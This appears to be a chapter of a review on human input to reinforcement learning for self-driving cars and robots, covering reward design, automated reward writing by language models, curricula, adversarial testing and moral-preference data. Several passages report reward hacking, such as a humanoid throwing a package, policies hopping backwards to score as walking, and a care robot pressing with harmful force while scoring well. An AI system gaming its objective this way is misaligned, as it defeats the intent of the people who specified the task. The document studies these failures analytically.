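The fault is easy to miss. On a 60-step test drive, the safe trip scores −6, and the crash scores higher only when a trip takes more than 101 steps. Discounting can also hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, the penalties for the 200-step trip total only −8.7, but with γ = 0.999 they total −18.1 and the crash again scores higher. Booth and colleagues found more generally that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings.

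A designer can find the fault without training anything, by writing down a few drives that everyone would rank the same way and adding up their rewards. Arriving safely should score higher than staying parked, which should score higher than crashing. Here the parked car scores 0, the crash −10.1 and the safe arrival −20, so the best outcome gets the lowest reward.

A bonus of 100 for arriving corrects the order, since the safe trip now scores 80, but the car may still be dangerous. Suppose that crashes happen halfway, for a score of −20, and let p be the chance of arriving safely. The average score for driving is 80p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds the parked car's 0 whenever p is above 0.2. Driving therefore scores higher on average than parking even if three trips in four end in a crash. For parking to score higher whenever crashes are more frequent than one in 100,000 trips, the designer would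 have to raise the crash penalty to about 8 million. A penalty that large can teach an unskilled policy never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

They ran these checks on published reward functions for autonomous driving. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven scored a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked. The other two got the order right but tolerated far too much risk. By the team's rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine would approve of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply.)

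Reward functions can also contain loopholes. If a car is rewarded for progress and not penalised for going back, it can collect reward forever by driving in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add extra rewards as hints without creating such a loophole. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), for instance minus the distance to the destination, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the car moves from s to s′. With γ = 1, the added reward over a full circle adds up to exactly zero because the gains and losses cancel. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly added hints, such as a reward for staying near the middle of the lane. None of the eight they examined closely discussed whether its hints avoided this kind of loophole.

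Trained researchers wrote all these reward functions, so human authorship doesn't guarantee a good one. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the policy behaved acceptably. That takes patience and expertise, and the repairs above take arithmetic, but the most creative step was probably the idea of comparing a drive with not driving at all.

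### Rewards written by programs

A program can do trial and error too. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and had it write 16 reward functions. The computer trained a policy with each function and kept the function whose policy performed best. GPT-4 then received statistics on how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. Five rounds in each of five independent runs produced 400 candidates per task.

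Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and report that it outperformed human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

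The human rewards came from the expert researchers who had designed the benchmark tasks, and the training settings had been tuned to make those rewards work. But the comparison did not control for effort. It compared one finished human reward with the winner of a 400-candidate search, which selected candidates by the same score used in the comparison.

Later work has improved the programs more than the human baselines they are compared with. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) reuses Eureka's human results, and *RF-Agent* (2026) again uses the benchmark designers' rewards as its human baseline. *RF-Agent* gives the competing search programs equal numbers of candidates but does not give any human designer the same number.

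A robot can score highly without doing what anyone wanted. In tests reported in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid trained on a Eureka reward delivered a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to keep contact and push. The paper's method, RDA, adds a model that examines videos of the trained policy. In one run, the robot pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. The model identified this and rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only while both hands touched the box.

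The table gives two scores for each method, both from 0 to 1. Success means reaching the goal, and alignment is GPT-4.1's rating of how well the behaviour fits the instruction.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
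| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The humanoid alignment scores are unfair to the human designers. The benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some, and GPT-4.1 scored the human rewards against instructions their designers had never seen. The success rates don't have this problem, and the human rewards do worse on those too.

A much stronger human baseline comes from racing. GT Sophy, a program that has beaten top players of the video game Gran Turismo, uses a reward function that reinforcement-learning experts and game designers refined over time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (led by a different Ma) tried to match GT Sophy, starting from a one-line request to win races within the rules and with good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the computer trained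 drivers on five. Another model picked the best driver, and one of the researchers wrote comments on it for the next round.

Of ten complete runs, three produced a driver that finished higher on average than GT Sophy. All ten drivers stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, which the team had taken from GT Sophy's worst results. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the researcher, only three of ten drivers stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. The difference in how many drivers stayed within the limits is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.003), though it comes from one track, one car and one commentator.

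This is good evidence that a person's input helped, but weaker evidence of human creativity. Pointing out that a car cuts corners takes attention and some knowledge of racing, but the language model did the inventing.

Whether the programs are creative depends on where one looks for novelty. The Eureka study measured how closely the machine-written rewards correlated with the human ones. Most correlations were weak, and a few rewards were both new and useful, as they correlated negatively with the human version yet worked much better. In Gran Turismo, the program's rewards also differed from GT Sophy's but hardly from one another. Once the team had adjusted the weights, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the program's best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of six such methods, likewise suggests that later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients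 of a weighted sum. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity within a fairly small space.

The same comparison tested 30 ideas for improving automated reward design, some from earlier papers and some from its own researchers. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback. Most of the new ideas people had come up with were not useful outside the setting they came from.

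Combining human and machine work can also produce a better reward than either does alone. When the Eureka team started the search from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at building a reward from them, which would mean the person contributed mostly common sense.

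### Human and automatic curricula

In their review, Emami and colleagues describe a curriculum by Braathen and co-authors for a drone that flies through cluttered three-dimensional spaces. An expert divided the training into ten levels, each with a wider range of possible obstacle counts than the last. Emami and colleagues credit the method with more reliable navigation and list its dependence on a human-defined curriculum as a limitation.

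Other drone projects use shorter versions of the same idea. *E2E-Fly* (2026) trains for racing first on an empty course, then with sparse obstacles, then with dense ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report faster laps and higher success rates than earlier methods, including in real flights. They combined the staged training with randomised simulator settings and changing scenes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stages alone.

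The curriculum that the Eureka team used to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen is a better candidate for creativity than putting fewer obstacles first, which is standard practice for experts. The team first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Someone had to see that the first task was the right preparation for the second. A policy trained on spinning from the start never completed a cycle.

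Hand-designed training stages can also hinder learning. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins training among widely spaced pillars and rewards the drone for staying near a precomputed best path. Rewarding one path impedes learning in cluttered surroundings, where the drone could pass many obstacles equally well on either side.

Automatic curricula adjust to the learner. In a search-and-rescue project that Emami and colleagues survey, the difficulty for a drone swarm depends on its recent success rate. More ambitious methods generate the tasks as well, and *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) cites several. One of them, PAIRED, by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, trains a program to build courses and pays it according to

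regret = score of a rival policy − score of the policy in training

The builder gets no reward for an impossible course, where both policies score 0, or for a course that both have mastered, where both score 1. It gets 0.6 for a narrow gap where the rival scores 0.9 and the learner scores 0.3. The builder therefore learns to make courses that are difficult for the learner but demonstrably possible. Self-play can have a similar effect, since the opponents improve along with the policy.

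Automatic curricula often automate only when the difficulty changes, while a person still decides what makes the task harder. In *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, the software changes the difficulty level after each episode according to a running average of results. The user writes the function that defines what a higher level changes, such as a stronger wind or a higher target.

Emami and colleagues report no test of Braathen's ten levels against an automatic sequence on the same drone task. Such a test would need to use equal training time and include the hours the expert spent on the levels. Without one, the human curriculum's success shows that ordering tasks can help, but does not show whether a person should do the ordering.

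### Inventing test scenes

The sofa sliding out of the van is an invented test scene typical of combinational creativity, since it combines familiar things (a van, an open door and furniture). A person can think of it in a moment, but turning it into a simulation takes longer, and a human writer will cover only a few versions.

*Adversarial search* covers many more cases. Engineers describe the scene with a set of numbers, such as how far ahead the sofa lands, how fast it slides and when the next oncoming car arrives. A program then varies the numbers to make the driving policy fail. If failure is the only goal, the search soon puts the sofa half a metre in front of a car doing 60 kilometres an hour, and engineers learn nothing from the crash. They therefore add a measure of plausibility. In 2018, Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer did this for self-driving cars with adaptive stress testing,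 which looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It ranks a failure with a probability of one in ten thousand above one with a probability of one in a billion.

Such a search is exploratory in Boden's sense, and the scene description sets its limits. If nobody included a van door that can open, the search will never produce the sofa. The obstacle generator in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* has the same limit. It can arrange trees in a forest in endless ways and also offers urban and indoor scenes, but a drone will encounter a washing line only if a user adds one.

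*Generative world models*, neural networks trained largely on recorded footage, loosen this restriction. They generate what a vehicle's cameras would show next, given its actions. Some accept a description in words, so an engineer can ask for a sofa in the road without programming one. But the recordings contain very few such scenes, so the models are likely to be least reliable at showing how a sofa slides and tumbles. Someone has to check whether a failure there was caused by the driving system or by unrealistic physics in the generated scene.

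A fair comparison would give human writers and a search program the same budget and count the distinct, plausible failures each found. Such results are hard to find. People are probably better at adding new types of event, while programs are clearly better at working through the variations.

People and programs can also share this work. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for a simplified driving task over four rounds, while a program proposed the environments in which to examine them. The researchers scored the resulting behaviour against a human-written list of seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping.

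### Whether the designers' creativity made the difference

None of the studies above measured designers' creativity and related it to the resulting policy. The correlations in the Eureka and Gran Turismo studies involve the novelty of machine-written rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners as they chose between reward functions, with and without a measure of how well each function fitted a stakeholder's preferences. It recorded their experience, such as graduate courses and research in reinforcement learning, but not their creativity, and they selected rewards instead of inventing them.

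The inference that creativity helped whenever a person designed a reward, curriculum or test scene has not been tested directly. An experimenter could test the creativity of several dozen designers, record their experience, give them all the same reward-design task, and train one policy on each reward with equal computing time. Creativity would need to be tested beforehand because usefulness is part of its definition, so judges who rated the rewards' creativity after seeing the results would find a correlation whether or not creativity had affected those results.

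Defenders of human input can reply that people still decide which failures are worth looking for. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) similarly argues that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance for itself. In Eureka's main experiments, the benchmark supplied that definition. When a person instead described in words how a simulated humanoid should run, it ran more slowly but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred the result.

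*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how badly a fixed reward definition can fail. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward for humanoid walking or crawling, but the human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot, which few people would call walking.

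Programs are starting to take over part of this role as well. In the Gran Turismo study, the model that compared drivers agreed with human judges 74 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 79 per cent. When the model had only video, as the humans did, its agreement with them fell to 63 per cent. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) goes further with a version of Eureka in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra builds the task environment and the evaluator before it writes any rewards, although it does not set the task itself.

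People also miss failures. In one simulated care task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and still scored well on the benchmark's main reward. Force is hard to see on video, and raters' judgements of whether the care tasks had succeeded correlated only weakly with the benchmark score. A force sensor would have detected the problem if someone had decided to count pain as a failure. That decision is important, but it depends more on caring about the patient than on having a new idea.

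## Ethical judgement as a training signal

Deciding to count a patient's pain as a failure is an ethical judgement. The term "ethical judgement" covers four different things, and only two of them can become training data.

A *quick moral preference* is the answer a person gives when shown two outcomes and asked which is better. It may take a few seconds, and nobody asks for a reason. A *considered judgement* is one a person makes after learning the facts, taking time to think and checking that they would decide similar cases the same way. *Authority* is the right to set a rule that others must follow, as a parliament does with speed limits. *Answerability* means having to explain the result and bear the consequences, such as paying damages.

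An algorithm can learn from people's preferences and considered judgements because both are opinions about which outcome is better. Labels cannot transfer authority or answerability, which belong to people and institutions. If ten thousand people click on a picture to spare a cyclist, the policy may learn to spare cyclists, but those people had no right to make that the rule and will not have to answer for it in court.

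A takeover is a poor record of ethical judgement in any of these senses. Goodall (2014) warns in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a program trained on human driving may learn how people behave instead of what they believe is right. His example is a driver who pushes a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself. Researchers have therefore mostly asked people to choose between outcomes.

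### From choices to weights

The best-known collection of quick moral preferences comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor saw 13 accidents involving a self-driving car and chose which of two groups of one to five characters would survive.

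One of the 13 accidents was entirely random. The other 12 tested six differences between the groups (gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number), with two accidents for each. The site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, so a preference for children cannot be explained by children crossing legally more often.

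The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The age effect was 0.49, the chance of sparing younger characters minus the chance of sparing older ones. In a straight choice between a younger and an older group, that means sparing the younger about three times in four. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak.

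To use such choices, an engineer has to turn them into numbers. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, did this with a logistic model. It gives each outcome a value u, which is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many of the people spared are young or are doctors. The chance that a visitor makes the car swerve is then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(swerve) − u(stay)]))

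Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a simplified model has fitted weights of 1.5 for each pedestrian spared and 0.5 for each passenger. With one pedestrian against one passenger, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that 73 per cent of people spare the pedestrian. With one pedestrian against three passengers, the difference is 0 and the model predicts an even split, so one pedestrian counts as much as three passengers. If both weights double, to 3 and 1, a pedestrian still counts as much as three passengers, but the prediction for the one-against-one case rises to 88 per cent. Because the percentage depends partly on how consistently people choose, it does not directly give the ratio between the weights.

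Thirteen answers give little information about one person's weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that individuals' weights vary around a group average, so that other people's answers could help estimate each person's weights. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 visitors, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. The model predicted these answers better than simpler versions that left out individual differences or the group average.

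Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that makes the choice itself. From 18,254,285 choices they fitted a separate model for each of 1,303,778 visitors, using a bell curve in place of the logistic function. They then averaged everyone's weights, and the system picks whichever outcome scores highest on the average. (They also criticise a scheme for allocating donated kidneys, which another team developed in parallel, for reading percentages as ratios. If people prefer a young patient nine times in ten, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much.)

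The averaged model chose the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging loses little. These tests did not measure whether the individual models match what the visitors think, and there is reason to doubt that they do, because each model has 23 weights and each visitor made only about 14 choices. In the team's tests with artificial voters, whose models had only ten weights, the method found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100.

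### From weights to a path

Suppose the car can get past the sofa in two ways. Path A runs close to a pedestrian, with injury risks of 0.02 for the pedestrian and 0.001 for the passenger. Path B runs close to oncoming traffic, with risks of 0.005 for the pedestrian and 0.03 for the passenger. A *weighted-risk planner* multiplies each person's risk by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the path with the lower total.

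With equal weights, path A scores 0.021 and path B scores 0.035, so the car takes A, which has the lower score. If the pedestrian counts three times as much, A scores 3 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.061 and B scores 3 × 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.045, so the car takes B. The car switches to B when the pedestrian's weight passes about 1.93. A survey that put the weight between 2 and 10 would settle this case, but a range of 1.5 to 2.5 would not, because it includes the switching point.

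Using a survey weight here also assumes that people would trade small risks at the same rate as deaths. Someone who would let three passengers die to save one pedestrian may not want to do that, and the Moral Machine had no questions about risks.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner of this kind without a survey. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses American crash records and depends on mass, speed, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or gender.

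Mass matters because of how a collision changes speeds. For road user A hit by road user B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (relative speed)

When a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 47.6 kilometres an hour and the car's by 2.4. The planner therefore estimates far more harm to the pedestrian than to the passenger before anyone has expressed a moral preference.

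The planner then adds up several penalties for each path, including the average risk over all road users, the differences between their risks, so that nobody bears much more than the rest, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. It gives less, but never zero, weight to the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Finally, it rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk if there is an alternative, so the car may have to stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking.

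Few members of the public will have a view on the value of γ, but it can decide whether the pedestrian or the passenger bears more risk. Suppose that the worst possible harm is 0.8 on path A and 0.5 on path B, that nobody broke a rule, and that the first three costs each have a weight of 1. The average risk is 0.0105 on A and 0.0175 on B, and the difference between the two people's risks is 0.019 on A and 0.025 on B. Both of these costs are lower on A, but the worst-harm cost is lower on B. With γ = 10, the totals are 0.137 for A and 0.043 for B, so the car takes B. With γ = 20, the totals are 0.0410 for A and 0.0425 for B, so the car takes A.

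Human judgement enters this planner through its design. Geisslinger and colleagues took their principles from moral philosophy and the recommendations of a European Commission expert group, and made the weights adjustable for different cultures. The planner calculates its paths and does not learn from ratings. A developer could train a policy on the same principles by including the negative of the total cost in the reward function.

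### Whether the opinions are stable and relevant

Training a car on survey answers makes sense only if people's opinions are stable and concern situations the car will face. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of 1,928 American participants in total, gives reason to doubt that these opinions are stable.

| Question | Participants | Result |
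|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% agreed |
| How likely are you to buy a car that minimises casualties, even if you and a relative die? | 259 | Median 19 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy one that protects its passengers at all costs? | Same 259 | Median 50 |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the law makes it minimise casualties? | 393 | Median 21 |
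| How likely are you to buy one without such a law? | Same 393 | Median 59 |

These answers can be consistent, because people can think a rule would be best for everyone and still want an exception for their own family. But a developer has to choose which question to ask, since one set of answers would lead the system to give the passenger more weight and the other would lead it to give the passenger less. Approval also depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one.

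The Moral Machine's visitors gave orderly answers. Of these visitors, 492,921 filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six characteristics that Awad and colleagues examined, including age, gender, income and religiosity, reversed the direction of any preference. Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas that their model rated as close, which would be odd if visitors were clicking at random. These findings are good reasons to believe that the site measured something real, but they are weaker evidence that people's views are stable, since predicting someone's next five answers in the same session is much easier than predicting their view a month later, or after an argument with a friend. Awad and colleagues expect that opinions may change once self-driving cars start killing identifiable people.

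Noothigattu and colleagues add that careless answers should largely cancel out in the average. This works for random errors, but averaging does not remove an error that most visitors share, however many millions take part.

The Moral Machine introduces one error by presenting every outcome as certain. A real car has only estimates, and it cannot tell what people do for a living. Noothigattu and colleagues list the missing probabilities and degrees of harm among their system's limitations. The weighted sum is also doubtful, because people do more than add up the value of the victims. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compares simple models of Moral Machine choices with neural networks, and its expanded choice model adds two moral principles to account for this.

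Goodall proposes showing people simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes and having them score how ethical the possible actions and results are, without the time pressure of a real crash. A neural network would learn from these scores, but only within fixed rules that developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists had agreed beforehand, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. The network would decide only the cases that these rules leave open.

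Such scores would be closer to considered judgements, and some evidence from another field suggests that careful participants give usable ones. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. Models trained on their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Unlike someone who spends five minutes on the Moral Machine, these people knew the work and would live with the results. The premise therefore fails for Moral Machine answers used as planner weights, but it could hold for a project like Goodall's.

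### Whether a majority can settle the matter

Even stable, relevant opinions might be a bad guide to what a car should do. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving issued ethical rules that address crash dilemmas. As Awad and colleagues recount, Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age. Germany put a similar ban into its road traffic law in 2021. A system that followed the preference of Moral Machine respondents for sparing the young would violate that ban.

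The objection to relying on the majority is that it would also justify rules for public roads that few people would defend. Moral Machine visitors favoured sparing executives over homeless people, although less strongly than they favoured sparing the young. If a majority preference is enough to justify sparing the young, it is also enough to justify sparing the rich.

Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have argued about ethics for centuries without agreeing, that the car must do something, and that society's views, considered or not, may be the best approximation available. They also restrict their system to cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law gives no answer. The restriction is sensible, but by adopting it they concede most of the objection. In Germany, the law would exclude age from the model before anyone's preferences were counted.

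It is also unclear whose majority should count. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their visitors' answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in a largely Asian and Islamic cluster than elsewhere, and strongest in a cluster of Latin American and some French-influenced countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, so giving less weight to rule-breakers, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, might seem fair in Germany and harsh elsewhere. The visitors were also self-selected, and the sample probably over-represents people who like technology.

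Averaging weights can also let one person outweigh a majority. Suppose two visitors lean slightly towards sparing the pedestrian, with weights of 0.5 each, and a third leans strongly the other way, with −2. The average is about −0.33, so the third visitor's preference prevails. A large fitted weight may reflect a strong opinion, and defenders of averaging may want strong opinions to have more influence. But it can also come from answering very consistently, which is easy for someone who always applies a crude rule.

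A popular preference about age can conflict with another plausible principle. Goodall cites crash statistics showing that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision. A planner that knew everyone's age and minimised deaths would therefore tend to protect the older driver, while most Moral Machine participants would spare the younger one. The German rule excludes both uses of age, and a developer can comply by keeping age out of the model, as Geisslinger and colleagues do.

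Awad and colleagues argue that a government that refuses to give children special status should know how unpopular this will be when a car kills children. They do not claim that the majority should decide. Their use of the data is reasonable, and it treats the answers as information for those who have authority over the rule.

The public does not always want its moral preferences to become law. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people whether the law should enforce sacrifices that save lives. Even for a car that could save ten pedestrians, average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100. The researchers add that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off safer cars. A majority can therefore approve of an action but oppose a rule that requires it, and a training label records only the approval.

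Answerability is even harder to get from a survey. Goodall points out that a crash decision follows logic that somebody programmed months or years earlier. He also warns that a manufacturer could hide extra protection for its own passengers inside a neural network, where outsiders might discover it only from long-term crash trends. If the manufacturer could reply that a million anonymous survey respondents had chosen the weights, the victim's family would have nobody to question. Bonnefon and colleagues also ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one moral setting over another shares the blame for what the car does.

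Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over...?*, worries that a program taught ethics from data will pick up people's prejudices. To avoid using human opinions, he proposes a reasoner that uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, and generates its own data for learning moral rules. This may keep out some prejudices, but a designer still has to decide what the reasoner counts as harm and how much weight to give it, so one designer makes the ethical judgement instead of many respondents.

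### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Researchers working on the Moral Machine assume that crash dilemmas deserve special attention. Awad and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often these dilemmas occur, but argue that society needs to agree in advance on how to resolve them, even if they are extremely rare. Bonnefon and colleagues add that with millions of cars on the road, even improbable events will happen, and that such cases will disproportionately affect public opinion.

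The objection is that ordinary driving may distribute far more harm than true dilemmas do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 passes 100 cyclists a day, and passing half a metre closer raises the risk of injury by one in ten million per pass. Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but across the fleet's million daily passes it adds up to one extra injury every ten days, or about 36 a year. To have the same effect, the fleet would have to face about 36 true dilemmas a year, each with one injury depending on the car's choice.

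Engineers make this kind of decision whether or not they regard it as ethical. Lu and colleagues' reward function excludes vehicles more than a metre away, which in effect gives any risk beyond that distance a weight of zero.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a similar omission in planners that minimise the risk to the automated vehicle. Its motion planner can switch between the perspectives of all the road users, so engineers can compare the resulting driving. Moving away from an oncoming lorry and towards a cyclist may look safe from the car's perspective, but it looks much worse from the cyclist's.

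Those who study dilemmas can answer that a planner can use one set of weights for both dilemmas and ordinary driving, since Geisslinger and colleagues follow the European expert group in treating a dilemma as the extreme case of managing risk. But questions about unavoidable deaths are poorly suited to finding out how much room a cyclist should get. People have experience of passing cyclists and of being passed, and developers can count the injuries that result from passing at a given distance. A team with a limited budget for human judgement should probably spend most of it on speeds and distances, although it will also need some rule for dilemmas. How frightening a pass feels should be rated separately from how much risk it imposes.

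### Language models as moral judges

Developers might not need people to supply moral judgements if a language model's were as good. In *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models Moral Machine-style dilemmas. The proprietary models and the open models with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human preferences, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models overemphasised particular principles. Because the comparison concerns quick moral preferences, a perfect match would mean that a model could predict what visitors to the Moral Machine website click. This includes their preference for sparing the young, which German law forbids a car to act on.

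Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to considered judgement in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. Participants rated advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the ethics columnist of the New York Times. These ratings measure how convincing the advice is, which matters for an adviser, but convincing advice can still be wrong. The problems were also personal ones that did not involve controlling a vehicle.

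Consistency is a stricter test, because a considered judgement about a case should not change with how the case is described. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared several models with American participants. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike the participants, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether a car should swerve, and "no" again when asked whether it should stay in lane. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, so later models may not share them.

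A developer who uses a language model to label driving scenes can easily check for this fault by asking every question in both forms and discarding contradictory answers. Such a check cannot give the model authority over the rule or make it accountable for a crash, and none of the three studies set out to test either.

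## Emotional intelligence and signals of comfort and fear

Emotional intelligence is a set of skills for dealing with one's own and other people's feelings. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced the concept in 1990 and later divided it into four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to direct one's thinking, understanding what causes them, and managing them. A driver behind a wobbling cyclist may need all four. She sees that the cyclist is nervous, lets her own unease sharpen her attention, works out that her car is frightening him, and drops back until he settles.

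An emotional reaction is only a signal and requires none of these skills. A passenger's pulse may jump when the car brakes hard, and it would jump just as much if the passenger were bad at reading people. Emotion-recognition software sorts such signals into categories like fear and surprise, which is at best part of perceiving emotions.

Writers on cars tend not to distinguish detecting an emotion from understanding it. In *Audiovisual affect recognition for autonomous vehicles*, Karas, Schuller and Schuller (2024) use "emotionally intelligent car" for a car that monitors its passengers' emotions and adjusts, for example, its assistant's voice. They also describe a proposal to adapt the driving style to passengers' facial expressions. Such a car could slow down whenever its software detects fear, without understanding what the passenger is afraid of.

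### Pulses, faces and error signals as reward

When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertip. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, turned this into a reward. Four licensed drivers steered through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes each with a sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict the strength of the pulse, from 0 to 1, from the camera image alone. The policy trained on

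λ · (task reward) + (1 − λ) · (predicted pulse strength)

so tense scenes, which weaken the pulse, earned less. With λ at about 0.25, the car learned faster than with the task reward alone, in tasks that rewarded speed, distance or reaching a goal. With λ close to 0, it stayed safe by hardly moving.

McDuff and Kapoor suspected that their network might only be measuring the distance to the wall indirectly. To test this, they replaced the predicted pulse with a formula for that distance, and the pulse version still did better on the speed task. This is the right kind of control, but the formula was a weak comparison because it ignored speed and the bend ahead.

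*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a system could learn without deliberate feedback from people's facial expressions, which are easier to record than their pulses. Seventeen people watched a cartoon taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car, and the viewers' pay depended on its earnings. A network learned to predict from their faces which of the three events had just happened. In live sessions with ten new viewers, the taxi used these predictions to work out which objects were worth collecting. Nine sessions ended with a better score than random driving would get, though that is a low bar.

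Other researchers use the *error-related potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity when a person sees something go wrong. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) tested this signal in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who modelled moral dilemmas.) They gave a simulated robot arm an extra reward of α(0.5 − p) at each step, where p is the decoded probability that the observer saw an error and α sets the weight of the signal. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without the signal, 37 per cent with α at 0.3 and only 14 per cent with α at 0.5.

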